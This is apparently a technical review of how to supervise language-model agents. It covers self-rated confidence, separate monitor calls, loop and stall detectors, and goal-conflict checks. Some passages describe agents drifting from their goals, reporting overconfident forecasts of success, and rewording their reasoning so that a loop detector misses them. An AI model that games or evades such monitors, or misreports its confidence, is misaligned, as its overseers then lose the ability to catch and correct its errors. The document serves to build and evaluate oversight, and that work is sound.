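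The on-track rating had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561 for detecting errors, where 0.5 is chance. These figures compare only steps at the same position in a solution, because every step after the first error counts as off track, so late steps are bad more often than early ones. Without this restriction, the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.692 to 0.739, while the on-track rating reached at most 0.600.

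The ratings were also inconsistent with each other. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The on-track ratings were almost the same as the rating for the latest step, rather than shrinking in this way.

Theron suggests three possible causes. A model that has just written a step may be biased towards judging it correct, it may be unable to check the mathematics at all, or it may have internal uncertainty that isn't reflected in the percentage it states. The experiment cannot distinguish between these because it never shows a model its own steps again in a fresh prompt. The cause affects which monitor to build. If it is bias, a second call to the same model could work, and if the stated percentage is the problem, token probabilities or a probe might do better.

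### Inserting doubt from outside

Theron tested whether the ratings influence what the model does next by cutting solutions off just after the faulty step, replacing both ratings and letting the model continue. Every model reached the right answer more often with both ratings set to 10% than with both set to 95%. Only the ratings differed between these versions, so they caused the improvement. A second set of runs added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the on-track rating was below 50%.

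Theron also inserted the same doubt after correct steps, to measure the harm from a false alarm. Each cell below shows the figure without the added instruction, then the figure with it.

| Model | Points gained when the step was wrong | Points lost when the steps were right | Precision needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.3 / 15.0 | 3.5 / 5.8 | 36% / 28% |
| Llama | 10.2 / 15.9 | 13.0 / 22.8 | 56% / 59% |
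| Mistral | 3.7 / 2.5 | 7.6 / 11.0 | 67% / 81% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 / 35.0 | 18.1 / 9.1 | 45% / 21% |

Unjustified low ratings hurt Llama more than the other models. With the instruction, it solved 53.4% of the problems after such a rating and 76.2% after a high one. It showed signs of backtracking in about 92% of its runs after a low rating, whether or not there was an error to find. The inserted rating made Llama reconsider, but it still could not reliably tell whether the original step was sound.

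Repair was limited too. Even when Theron inserted a sentence naming the faulty step, no model corrected more than 43% of its errors.

The last column of the table gives the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) that a monitor must exceed for inserted doubt to help on average. This threshold is L / (G + L), where G is the gain on wrong steps and L is the loss on right ones. It restates the condition from Anderson and colleagues, D × V > F × I. For Llama with the instruction, the threshold is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. The invented monitor with 30 correct alarms out of 62 has a precision of 48%, at which inserted doubt would help Qwen and Phi-4 but harm Llama and Mistral.

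These thresholds are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that a correct alarm comes exactly at the first wrong step. A monitor that checks every step also has more chances to disrupt good reasoning. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of correct steps, a run of five correct steps will pass without one only 77% of the time. Phi-4's figures are less certain than the others because they come from just 25 problems.

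### Asking after the answer is complete

Some larger models do better when the question comes after a finished answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 short items in six tasks, which covered areas such as learning from examples, social reasoning and attention. In five of the tasks, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

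Δ = P(withdraw | incorrect) − P(withdraw | correct)

If a withdrawal counts as an alarm, Δ is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For a yes-or-no signal like this one, AUROC equals (1 + Δ) / 2, which allows a rough comparison with the mathematics experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average Δ of 39.4 percentage points, or an AUROC of about 0.70. GPT-5.4 had 27.9 points, or about 0.64. Gemini 3.1 Pro had −1.0 points, which is no better than chance.

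All four Gemini models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong, so a supervisor that relied on their withdrawals would almost never intervene. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers across the five tasks, although on four of them every answer that Cacioli scored was correct. A supervisor that acted on R1's withdrawals would interrupt almost everything.

A builder can't tell from accuracy which kind of model they have. The correlation between accuracy and Δ was 0.16, so the two are closer to unrelated, though Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and sensitivity as largely inverted. A model with a good average can also be weak in one area. Sonnet's Δ was 8.3 points on the learning task and 93.0 on the task of comparing magnitudes. On six learning items designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every item wrong, kept every answer and bet that each one was correct.

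The sixth task tested whether models take their limits into account before answering. A model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor themselves without regulating their behavior. But the scoring allows a simpler explanation, because a hint limited the model to half a point, so answering directly was the better choice whenever it had a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet averaged about 0.91 points per item, which suggests that answering directly was usually sensible.

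Each model was tested on each item only once, and moving the cut-offs between profiles by five percentage points changes the profile of about half the models. The broad contrast between Sonnet and Gemini is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but the exact ranking may not hold.

### Introspection and forecasts of success

Other researchers have tested whether models can monitor their own activations. In one type of experiment, they add a concept's activation pattern to a model's activations and test whether the model can identify it. The metacognition survey by Liu and colleagues reports that models can do this in some settings, but the ability is fragile. In another type, a model gets examples in its prompt and must then report or control a particular pattern in its own activations. Models with about 8 to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance, though apparently for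 only a small part of their internal activity.

These results are evidence that the model has real access to its internal states, because it could not have read the answer in the text. But detecting an injected concept is still far from monitoring a plan, because the experimenter adds the concept as a distinct signal, and a plan that has stopped making sense may leave no such signal.

Newer models may also be better at describing how they decide. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cash and Oppenheimer, who found that GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave to different factors about as well as people can, but did not find this ability in GPT-4o. An agent that can explain why it chose a plan gives a supervisor more information, but the plan may still be bad even if the explanation is accurate.

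An agent's forecasts of its own success are closer to what a supervisor needs. Barkan and colleagues, whose results Liu and colleagues summarise, asked leading models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. The predictions were better than chance, but they did not improve as the models became more familiar with the tasks, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. The models were systematically overconfident in the tests, which included SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. A builder could therefore use such forecasts to choose which tasks to supervise more closely, but should not treat a forecast of 90% as a 90% chance of success.

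Tasks that combine several skills make the overconfidence worse. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) asked 16 models to predict their performance on questions that each combined two subject areas. Every model had average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. Most agent tasks also combine skills. Fixing the invoicing library takes arithmetic, programming and a correct reading of the user's instructions, and a model's confidence in each skill doesn't reliably predict how it will do on the whole task.

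### Giving a model its own record

In some conditions of the main experiment in Wang's benchmark, the experimenter tells the model what its weaknesses are, so the experiment does not depend on the model's ability to notice them. Wang first measured the models on 5,000 questions in eight subject areas. An area counted as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts from different areas. They could answer a part themselves, use a tool or defer to someone else.

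The confident failure rate is the share of weak-area parts that a model answered by itself and got wrong. Wang compared four conditions:

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model receives no information about itself | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own calibration scores | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside router enforces limits based on the scores | 0.143 |

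Showing models their own scores made no significant difference. Adding the instruction lowered the rate significantly, by about 9 points, so Wang's claim that only an external constraint is effective goes too far. The constraint did have by far the largest effect. It was a fixed rule outside the model that sent parts in weak areas to a tool or a person instead of the model.

That drop is less impressive than it looks, because the rate counts only parts that the model answers itself, and the router stops the model from answering in its weak areas. The rate therefore has to fall almost by definition. In a separate comparison, Wang found that routing by area reduced the rate to zero. The size of the reduction varies between analyses, from 53% to 76%.

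The effect on the whole system is more informative. With the router, the share of parts that models handled themselves fell from 89.8% to 45.7%, and their accuracy on those parts rose from about 36% to 46%. Much of that autonomy was worth losing, since the models had been getting most of their parts wrong. But the share of all parts that models answered correctly by themselves also fell, from 32.4% to 21.0%, and 38.7% of the parts that the router handed over did not need to be handed over.

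The benefit therefore depends on how often the tool or person receiving the work gets it right. If the recipient always does, the system's success rate rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. In a sample of 540 handovers, however, recipients were right only 50.2% of the time. With recipients about that accurate, the success rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, and Theron concludes that it is monitoring. Both can be right about their own experiments, which tested different things. Theron tested whether a model notices a particular mistake while making it, and whether a doubtful number in its own solution changes what it writes next. Wang gave the model general information about its weak subjects and measured whether it then declined to answer. A model could respond to doubt about one step in its solution and still ignore a table showing its score in spatial reasoning.

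A supervisor that passes an alarm back to the agent should include an instruction as well as a score. In Wang's experiment, scores had an effect only when an instruction came with them. In Theron's, doubt led to more corrected errors in three of four models when the prompt included an instruction for responding to it.

### Putting the monitor in a separate call

A less drastic alternative to a router is to have a language model judge the work in a separate call from the one that produced it. *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MetaCrit that does this. One agent writes an answer, and a monitoring agent assesses it but cannot change it. A control agent then critiques the reasoning and proposes corrections, and a fourth agent combines their outputs into the final answer.

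Hou and colleagues give two arguments for separating the monitor from the agent. First, a model that writes and judges in one call tends to favour its own output. Second, a component that both judges and rewrites commits itself to a change when it produces a critique, so it may "correct" answers that were right. A read-only monitor can conclude that an answer is fine and leave it alone. The losses Theron measured after correct steps show why that option matters.

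With GPT-3.5-Turbo in all four roles, MetaCrit scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This was 4.8 points above the best of twelve other methods. On 50 harder questions with counterfactual premises, it scored 84% against 82%, which is not a significant difference. MetaCrit also raised the TruthfulQA score of Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, from 94.3% to 98.8%.

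This supports separate calls with separate instructions, but not necessarily separate models, because one model plays all four roles in MetaCrit. A fresh call can remove the bias towards a step the model has just written. It can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so the monitor may accept the same false premise as the generator. The tests also used single questions. MetaCrit runs all four agents on every input, so using it at every step of a 60-step task would take 240 calls. A builder would therefore probably reserve it for important decisions.

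One argument against relying on outside components at all is that self-improving agents need their own ability to evaluate and adapt how they learn (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025, *Position*). Mechanisms that people design in advance contain fixed assumptions about the agent, which can become wrong as the agent improves or meets new kinds of tasks. Wang's router has this weakness. Unless someone remeasures the weak areas after a model upgrade, the router will keep taking away work that the new model can do.

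But Liu and van der Schaar write about how agents learn over time, not how to catch an error during one task. They also favour sharing these responsibilities between people and agents. Their argument is a good reason to recheck any rule in a supervisory layer that is based on an agent's abilities. It has less force against a software test, which checks the result without assuming anything about the agent's abilities.

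### How far the results apply to frontier agents

The near-chance AUROCs from the mathematics experiment may not hold for frontier agents. The four models were small, and none was a reasoning model, trained to deliberate at length before answering. Phi-4, the largest, monitored itself no better than the others, but a range of 7 to 15 billion parameters is too narrow to establish a trend.

Model size probably doesn't fully explain the poor results. Gemma 3 12B, which is in the same size range, had an average Δ of 21.0 points in Cacioli's tests, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.61. This fits the idea that a model judges a finished answer better than a step it is still using, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

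Self-monitoring also doesn't improve steadily with model size. On the task Cacioli designed to measure it most directly, Δ rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, from 17.1 to 27.7 points, but fell in the Qwen family, from 30.1 to 11.2, and stayed roughly flat in Gemma. Training a model to reason has no consistent effect either, since DeepSeek R1 withdrew almost everything and a reasoning version of Qwen kept almost everything.

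Wang reports that larger Llama models were more accurate but did not have a smaller "MIRROR gap", and takes this as evidence that scale does not fix self-knowledge. But the gap is a poor measure of self-knowledge. It is the difference between a model's accuracy when it has to place a bet and its accuracy when it simply answers, so it doesn't measure whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

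The best direct evidence on self-monitoring in frontier models is Cacioli's, which shows that it is useful in some models and almost absent in others. But Cacioli tested short questions with a fixed set of answers. In a long agent run, the mistake may be a decision made 20 steps earlier that looked reasonable at the time. On the other hand, an agent gets evidence that a model solving a mathematics problem on its own does not. For example, a failed test can reveal the mistake, and the agent may then recover without help.

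A builder can find out whether a particular agent can monitor itself by repeating the measurement on that agent. The agent rates its steps while the supervisor records without intervening, and an independent person or program then locates the errors. If the ratings don't separate good steps from bad ones at similar points in a run, they should not be used to trigger interventions.

### Which monitor to use

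Self-report is good enough when a missed error does little harm and a later step will catch it. An agent that summarises 50 documents could mark the summaries it is least sure of, so a person reads those first. Even weakly informative ratings help set that order. Low ratings can prompt a closer look, but the agent's confidence should never be a reason to skip a check that the task would otherwise need.

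A second model helps when no test exists but a careful reader could find the problem. It is most useful when it has information that the agent has lost or overlooked, such as the rule about the public interface in the invoicing run. In that case, even a second copy of the agent's model could help. If serious harm could result from both models missing the same problem, using a model from another developer is a sensible precaution, although MetaCrit doesn't test whether this works better.

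Some checks have to be independent of any model's judgement, such as whether code runs, whether a payment matches an invoice, and whether the agent has permission to delete a file. A payment of 41.31 doesn't match an invoice for 41.30, however confident the model is that it does. When a definite check exists, it should decide whether the task is complete, and the agent should not be able to edit the check.

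An outside check can miss problems it doesn't test for. For example, all 48 of the invoicing library's tests could pass even if a change to `total()` broke some of the 14 calls to it in other packages. A second automatic check could compare the function's arguments before and after the edit. If an action is irreversible and nobody can write a check for it, it should require a person's approval, however confident the agent and its monitor are.

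## Detecting loops, stalls and constant replanning

A monitor can detect many loops without judging the agent's reasoning. The simplest method is to count steps. With slightly more effort, it can compare each action and result with earlier ones, or check whether anything has improved. It needs a language model or a probe only when the agent repeats itself in new words, and the evidence for those two methods is the weakest.

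### How often agents loop

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts loops on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need many rounds of tool calls. A run counts as looping if the agent repeats even one earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history, 57.3% when the surrounding program summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when it did so at 2,048 tokens.

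Missing records explain part of this increase. Chen and colleagues took 300 compressed histories and deleted the record of the latest call from a copy of each. The model repeated that call 48.8% of the time without the record and 3.3% of the time with it. But a quarter of the compressed runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context, and at least 52% of runs contained loops even when the summaries listed past actions. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that an agent will avoid an action just because an earlier attempt is listed in its notes.

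Across six models, 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them. Hard tasks could cause both the looping and the failure, and one result suggests they often do. When Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 25.3% of tasks, compared with 25.1% without the blocker. Training the same model to avoid its own loops cut the loop rate to 6.1% and the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but raised success only to 25.9%. For this model, a loop mainly indicates wasted steps. Such training helped the larger Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

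Loops make up a smaller share when researchers sort failures by cause. An early version of *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) attributed 5 of 42 failures (12%) of a single agent operating Android phones to repetitive loops, and a later version attributed 20 of 105 (19%). Loops matter more among runs that exceed their task limit. According to Chen and colleagues, the AgentBench evaluation found that repetition was the main reason agents exceeded it.

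### Why reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied repetition within a single response. They gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times. This test takes little enough computation to run while a model is still generating its response.

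At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model it learned from, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

One cause of looping is that going back can be easier to learn than going forward. Suppose the training examples move forward 70% of the time and return to an earlier point 30% of the time. If a model can't tell which of five forward steps is correct, it gives each one 14%. Returning keeps its full 30%, so a model that always picks the most probable option goes back every time. In general, if the examples go back with probability p and the model can't distinguish between n forward steps, each forward step gets (1 − p)/n, and going back is the most probable option whenever p > (1 − p)/n. Pipis and colleagues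 trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with this 70–30 split, and the models looped at low temperature.

Models also tend to repeat the same small errors. In one example, a model made a mistake about divisibility, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Each time a model repeats a piece of text, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Raising the temperature reduces looping by making the model's choice of words more random, but the responses are still longer than necessary.

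The invoicing agent may be in a similar position, with two edits that are easy to produce and a correct fix that is hard to find. This is only an analogy, since Pipis and colleagues studied text rather than tool calls. If it holds, telling the agent to stop repeating itself won't make the correct fix easier to find.

### A limit on steps

A step limit is the simplest detector, but a long run is not necessarily failing. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, analysed 347 runs of DunCrew, a general-purpose agent, and wrote seven rules for supervising it. One rule ended runs at 12 steps. Deng switched it off after finding that tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all tasks.

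The paper doesn't give the number of long runs, and one failure in 38 would produce the same percentage. Across all 347 runs, the correlation between length and success was 0.067, not statistically significant. Failed runs were slightly shorter on average than successful ones, so a run that reached step 15 had already passed the steps where many others failed. The data are a good reason not to stop DunCrew at step 12, but they don't show that long runs are better.

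Deng found the opposite pattern in 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent. Runs that solved the problem averaged 16.0 steps, while those that didn't averaged 30.1. A step limit that suits one agent may therefore be wrong for another.

### Repeated actions with repeated results

The next detector keeps a record of every action and its result. Chen and colleagues write the record for step t as

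xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

where aₜ is the tool call, oₜ is the result, and κ rewrites the call in a standard form so that formatting differences don't count. The detector flags step t if xₜ equals any earlier record. Looking up each record in a hash table takes almost no time.

Deciding what to compare is harder. Test output often includes a running time, so two identical failures won't match unless the monitor masks it. The monitor can also mistake a new attempt for a repeated one. If an agent tries a new fix and the test fails with the same number as before, the call and the result both match an earlier step, even though the agent has learned that the new fix doesn't work either. For a coding agent, the record should therefore also include the state of the files.

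OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default and can halt the run. According to its documentation, it searches the history since the last user message for five patterns:

- the same action gives the same result at least four times
- the same action gives an error at least three times
- the agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress
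- two action–result pairs alternate for at least six cycles
- the agent repeatedly gets errors because its context window is full

The detector ignores timestamps and event IDs but compares the thought that accompanies each action. An agent that gives a new explanation each time it runs the same command may therefore avoid detection.

Minitap, the phone agent that Favreau and colleagues built, compares states as well as actions. Its detector computes a hash, a short code that changes when the content changes, from the open app and the elements on the screen. It masks clocks and ignores the elements' positions. The detector raises an alarm in any of three situations:

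- the agent takes the same action in the same state at least three times in the last 12 transitions
- three actions in a row leave the screen unchanged, not counting notes and waits
- the last eight transitions include at most two distinct screens

After raising an alarm, the detector cannot raise another for three transitions. If it raises two alarms before the agent reaches a screen it has never seen, the detector marks the current subgoal as failed and returns control to the planner.

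The evidence that this helps is weak. The early version of the paper reported that removing "meta-cognitive reasoning" reduced success from 100% to 91% on 116 phone tasks, but that mechanism was a language model reviewing its own history for cycles, not the rule-based detector. A later version tested the detector separately. The detector fired 43 times in 232 runs, and removing it changed the success rate by 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to +6.1. With an interval that wide, the detector could be moderately useful or moderately harmful.

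### Cycles of several steps

A single repeated record may be harmless, such as when an agent reopens a file to check a detail. A repeated sequence is stronger evidence of a loop. To find one, the monitor compares the last k records with the k before them, and reports a cycle of length k if

xₜ₋ᵢ = xₜ₋ᵢ₋ₖ for every i from 0 to k − 1

A loop detector can compare the agent's last k actions with the k actions before them, starting at k = 1 and increasing k up to a maximum. With a maximum of 10, this takes at most 55 comparisons of individual actions per step. Checking k = 1 finds an action repeated immediately, and checking k = 2 finds an alternation between two actions. Requiring the sequence to appear three times instead of two reduces false alarms.

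This method misses loops whose intermediate steps vary, but searching for any earlier match would find them. It makes sense to run both and treat a full cycle as the more serious alarm.

### A false alarm on polling

Loop detectors can flag repetition that a task requires. Suppose an agent starts a software build that takes five minutes and checks its status every 30 seconds. The first nine checks return "running", and the tenth returns "finished". Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the second to ninth checks count as looping actions. OpenHands would flag the fourth check if the accompanying thought also stayed the same. OpenRouter, a service that connects applications to language models, offers a loop detector that by default blocks a call once the streak reaches three.

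If the status included a percentage, each result would be new, and the rule from Chen and colleagues would correctly not trigger. But a monitor that masks changing numbers to catch other loops would also mask the percentage, and could wrongly flag the polling as a loop. Without masking, a monitor could miss a hung build that keeps reporting a new elapsed time.

OpenRouter lets developers record repeated calls without blocking them for tools whose repeats are known to be harmless. Minitap excludes waits from its unchanged-screen rule, though as Favreau and colleagues describe it, three waits on the same screen could still trigger the rule about repeated state–action pairs. A better solution is to configure the monitor with a list of the tools that wait for something and a time limit for each, based on how long the job normally takes. The agent can then check any number of times within the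 limit, and the monitor still raises an alarm if a build hangs.

### Measuring progress directly

An agent can also stall without repeating anything, for example by reading one irrelevant file after another. To detect this, the monitor needs a progress score, such as the number of passing tests or completed subgoals. It records the best score so far and raises an alarm after w steps without improvement.

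A small w will interrupt an agent that is still gathering information, because reading a file doesn't make a test pass. To avoid this, the monitor can also count the steps since the agent last received a result it had not seen before. Minitap similarly checks for never-seen screens. New information is weaker evidence of progress than a better score, because an agent can keep finding new but useless pages. This count should therefore have a limit too.

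Deng measures progress without reading any content. A program uses the tool call to label most steps as exploring (X), executing (E) or verifying (V), while the agent itself labels planning steps (P). One rule warns the agent after 12 exploring steps in a row. Deng raised the limit from eight because runs with 8 to 12 such steps in a row succeeded about as often as others.

The rule fired in 146 of the 246 runs after Deng introduced the system, and 98.6% of those runs succeeded. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the warnings rescued many of those runs or most never needed them. Overall success rose from 88.1% before the rules to 94.3% after them, but the tasks may also have changed. The reported run lengths are inconsistent. They average 22.2 steps before the rules and 14.0 after, but 8.7 across all runs, which is impossible if the three figures measure the same thing.

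In the SWE-agent data, the longest series of exploration averaged 4.8 steps in solved runs and 11.0 in unsolved ones. Agents followed an edit with a check 54.2% of the time in solved runs and 28.1% in unsolved ones. These are only correlations, but a series of edits without a test is easy to detect, and a reminder to run the tests adds little overhead.

### Plans that keep changing

To detect plan churn, a monitor can use the distance from Fox and colleagues, which counts the actions that appear in one plan but not the other:

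D(P, Q) = |P \ Q| + |Q \ P|

If two eight-step plans share five steps, each has three steps that the other lacks, so the distance between them is 6. The measure ignores order, so the distance between a plan and its reverse is 0. It also depends on matching steps correctly, and a language-model agent may word the same step as "fix the rounding" in one version and "correct how totals round" in the next. Each plan item therefore needs a fixed identifier, or a model has to match the items by meaning.

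A large distance between the old plan and the new one is justified when the world differs from what the agent expected or when the goal changes. Fox and colleagues say these are the two cases in which a new plan must replace the old one. For a language-model agent, the evidence of either would be a failed step, an unexpected result or a new message from the user.

The monitor should also compare each plan with all earlier versions. If an agent switches from plan A to plan B and back to A, each rewrite looks like a large change, but the distance between the first and third versions is 0. The agent is looping, and it should have to give a reason for returning to a plan it abandoned.

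Deng found a simpler sign of constant replanning, in which the agent plans, explores and then plans again. Of the 42 runs with this pattern, 83.3% succeeded, compared with about 94% of the others. It was the only three-step pattern significantly linked to failure, but there are up to 64 of them, so one could easily pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A good agent also produces this pattern when it looks something up and improves its plan, so the pattern is a reason to compare the two plans rather than to interrupt the agent.

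### Judging repetition by meaning

An agent can loop without repeating a command or phrase, for example by arguing for one position, then another, then returning to the first in different words. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) tested two monitors for such problems, using Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model.

One monitor uses a separate call to the agent's own language model. After every second step, it reads the three most recent steps and labels the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If it finds a problem, it adds advice to the agent's context. The monitoring took about 11% of the running time.

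The other monitor is a probe that averages the 2,560 activation values at layer 28 of the model's 42 over the last ten tokens. A logistic regression turns these averages into a probability that the reasoning has degraded, and the monitor intervenes when the probability exceeds 0.55. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe added no measurable running time.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.840 in cross-validation, but on only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. The labels came from the language-model monitor, so the figure measures how well the probe predicts that monitor's labels, which may be wrong. It was also the best result from four layers, and the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. When Khan and Khan collected data again, they got only three degraded examples out of 32, too few to calculate an AUROC.

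They also report that the language-model monitor reduced repetition by 52–62% on tasks likely to cause loops, but the detailed results behind this range cover two sessions on one task, the liar paradox. In one session, the average word overlap between consecutive steps fell from 0.367 to 0.176. Across six tasks, the average effect on repetition was close to zero. Word overlap is also a poor measure because it can't detect when an agent repeats an argument in new words.

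Khan and Khan report that the monitors helped on open-ended tasks but had neutral or harmful effects on structured ones, such as choosing a database. They measure the change in quality as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For structured tasks, they give an average of −0.29 for the language-model monitor and 0.00 for the probe, but their results for the two structured tasks average −0.03 and +0.37, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

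Each condition had only three runs per task, which is too few to settle the question. The standard error of d is about 0.8 with samples this small. If five of the six runs get the same score and one supervised run gets a lower one, d is −0.82, a value that appears three times in the results. By chance alone, all three runs in one condition would beat all three in the other one time in ten. In some experiments, the supervised runs matched or beat the unsupervised ones even though the monitor never intervened. A monitor that adds nothing to the agent's context can't have improved the scores, so any gain in those experiments is probably noise.

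These results justify further tests of activation probes, but a builder shouldn't let one interrupt an agent yet.

### The detectors applied to the invoicing run

The table shows when each detector would first raise an alarm in the 26-step invoicing run, assuming the monitor masks running times in the test output.

| Detector | First alarm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat, from Chen and colleagues | Step 11 | The test returns 41.31, as it did at step 7 |
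| Length rule that Deng switched off | Step 12 | The run reaches 12 steps |
| Last four steps compared with the four before | Step 13 | Steps 10–13 repeat steps 6–9 |
| Eight steps without a new result | Step 17 | The last new result came at step 9 |
| Minitap's rules, with file contents as the state | Step 3 | Three steps in a row change no file |
| OpenHands | None | No pattern matches |

The exact-repeat rule works here because the agent runs the same test command each time, even though it keeps rewriting its edits. The four-step comparison finds the cycle only if the monitor compares the code each edit produces, after removing comments and standardising variable names.

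Minitap's unchanged-screen rule raises a false alarm at step 3 because reading files doesn't change them, whereas most actions on a phone change the screen. Without that rule, Minitap's limit of two distinct states would detect the loop at about step 13. The OpenHands detector looks for two alternating pairs, but this loop contains four, made up of two edits and two test results. The test results alone alternate for only four cycles, and the detector requires six.

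Deng's four letters would make the loop look healthy. The agent alternates between editing and testing, and in the SWE-agent data the sequence explore, edit, verify, edit was about twice as frequent in solved runs as in unsolved ones. Plan distance doesn't help either. The plan stays the same throughout the loop, and at step 23 the agent replaces one item, for a distance of 2. Eight failed tests are a good reason to change the plan, but the new item may break the public interface, which the distance doesn't measure.

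At steps 24 and 25, the exact-repeat rule fires again because the agent reopens unchanged files. More importantly, the agent's reasoning considers the optional argument three times without deciding. A language model that read the last three steps could notice this at step 26. But three steps are too few to show even one full round of the earlier four-step loop, so the monitor should also give the model a list of the repeats found by the simpler detectors.

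## Detecting conflicts between objectives

The loop detectors found the invoicing agent's repeated edits, but none of them could tell whether its new plan item breaks the rule about the public interface. That takes a monitor that knows what the agent should achieve and what it must leave alone. Such a monitor has to look for four kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | Example | What a detector compares |
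|---|---|---|
| Two goals cannot both be met | A trip must cost under €500, and the only flight costs €600 | All goals and constraints with the available options |
| The steps for two goals undo each other | One task fills a test database, and another empties it before the first has finished | The effects of each step with the conditions that other steps still need |
| Instructions from different sources disagree | The operator forbids refunds, and a customer asks for one | The instructions, with their sources and priorities |
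| Goal drift | An agent told to save money gradually starts paying extra for speed | A long stretch of actions with the original goal |

These problems need separate detectors. The database conflict is caused by timing, so running the tasks one after the other resolves it. Reordering steps doesn't resolve the flight conflict because it doesn't lower the price. Drift may involve no conflicting instructions, and each action may look like a small, reasonable exception.

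### Conditions and effects in belief-desire-intention agents

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that hold explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans. Programmers write the plans in advance, so they can list the conditions each plan needs and the effects it has. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, divides a goal into a description of the state sought and a set of plans for achieving it. A program that has both the description and the plans can check for interference between goals before the agent acts.

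Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003) studied conflicts between an agent's goals in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, explain that Thangarajah's work arranges goals and plans in a tree. Each goal branches into alternative plans, only one of which the agent needs, and each plan branches into subgoals, all of which the agent must achieve. Every node has a summary of what lies below it, which classes an effect as definite if it occurs whichever plans the agent picks and as potential if it occurs only with some of them.

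One example is a Mars rover that has to analyse soil at site A and transmit the results. It has two plans for transmitting, and in one of them it first drives closer to the lander, so leaving site A is a potential effect of transmitting.

Suppose the rover also has to analyse soil at site B. Driving to A makes the condition "at A" true, and it must stay true until the rover has analysed the soil at A. If the plan has the rover drive to B between these two steps, the monitor flags the drive, and the rover could postpone it. In general, if one step makes a condition true and a later step needs it, the monitor flags any step of another goal that comes between them and makes the condition false. Without this check, the rover might travel back and forth between the sites. A loop detector would eventually find that cycle, but only after the rover had wasted energy.

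The tree can also show when two goals compete for a resource, because each summary includes the least and the most that a goal could use. Suppose the rover has 100 units of energy, the first goal needs 50 to 70, and the second needs 40 to 60. The minimum total is 90, so the rover can pursue both goals if it picks plans that use little enough energy. If the second goal needed at least 60, the minimum total would be 110, and the rover should reject one of the goals.

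Shaw and colleagues implemented this kind of reasoning with a different technique and measured the benefit. In one experiment, agents had 30 goals that used five types of resource. When resources were scarce or moderate, the agent that checked them first achieved 36–96% more goals than one that started every goal at once, in about the same time. In another experiment, with 20 goals whose steps could interfere, the agent without checks failed even when resources were plentiful. The comparison favors the method, though, because the experiments didn't include an agent that finished each goal before starting the next. Such an agent would probably have avoided most of the interference too.

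Shaw and colleagues also proved that deciding whether any schedule achieves all the goals is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A monitor can quickly find one threatened condition, but it can't always establish that two goals are incompatible. Even platforms built around explicit goals often lack the check for threatened conditions. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls them "surprisingly naive" in how they handle interactions between goals.

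### What a language model's goals lack

A language-model agent usually receives its goals as sentences in a prompt. "Make the invoice test pass without changing the public interface" contains a goal and a constraint, but the agent has no separate record of which is which, how to check either one, or which takes priority. Its actions also don't come with a list, written in advance, of what they might change or undo. A shell command, for example, can change any file it has permission to write.

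A supervisory layer can restore some of this by keeping its own list outside the agent's context. For the invoicing task, the list might look like this:

| Item | Type | Source | Priority | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the public interface stays the same | Constraint | User | 1 | Compare the arguments and return values of public functions with the originals |
| G1: the invoice test passes | Goal | User | 2 | Run the test |
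| G2: the other 47 tests still pass | Goal | Inferred | 2 | Run all tests |

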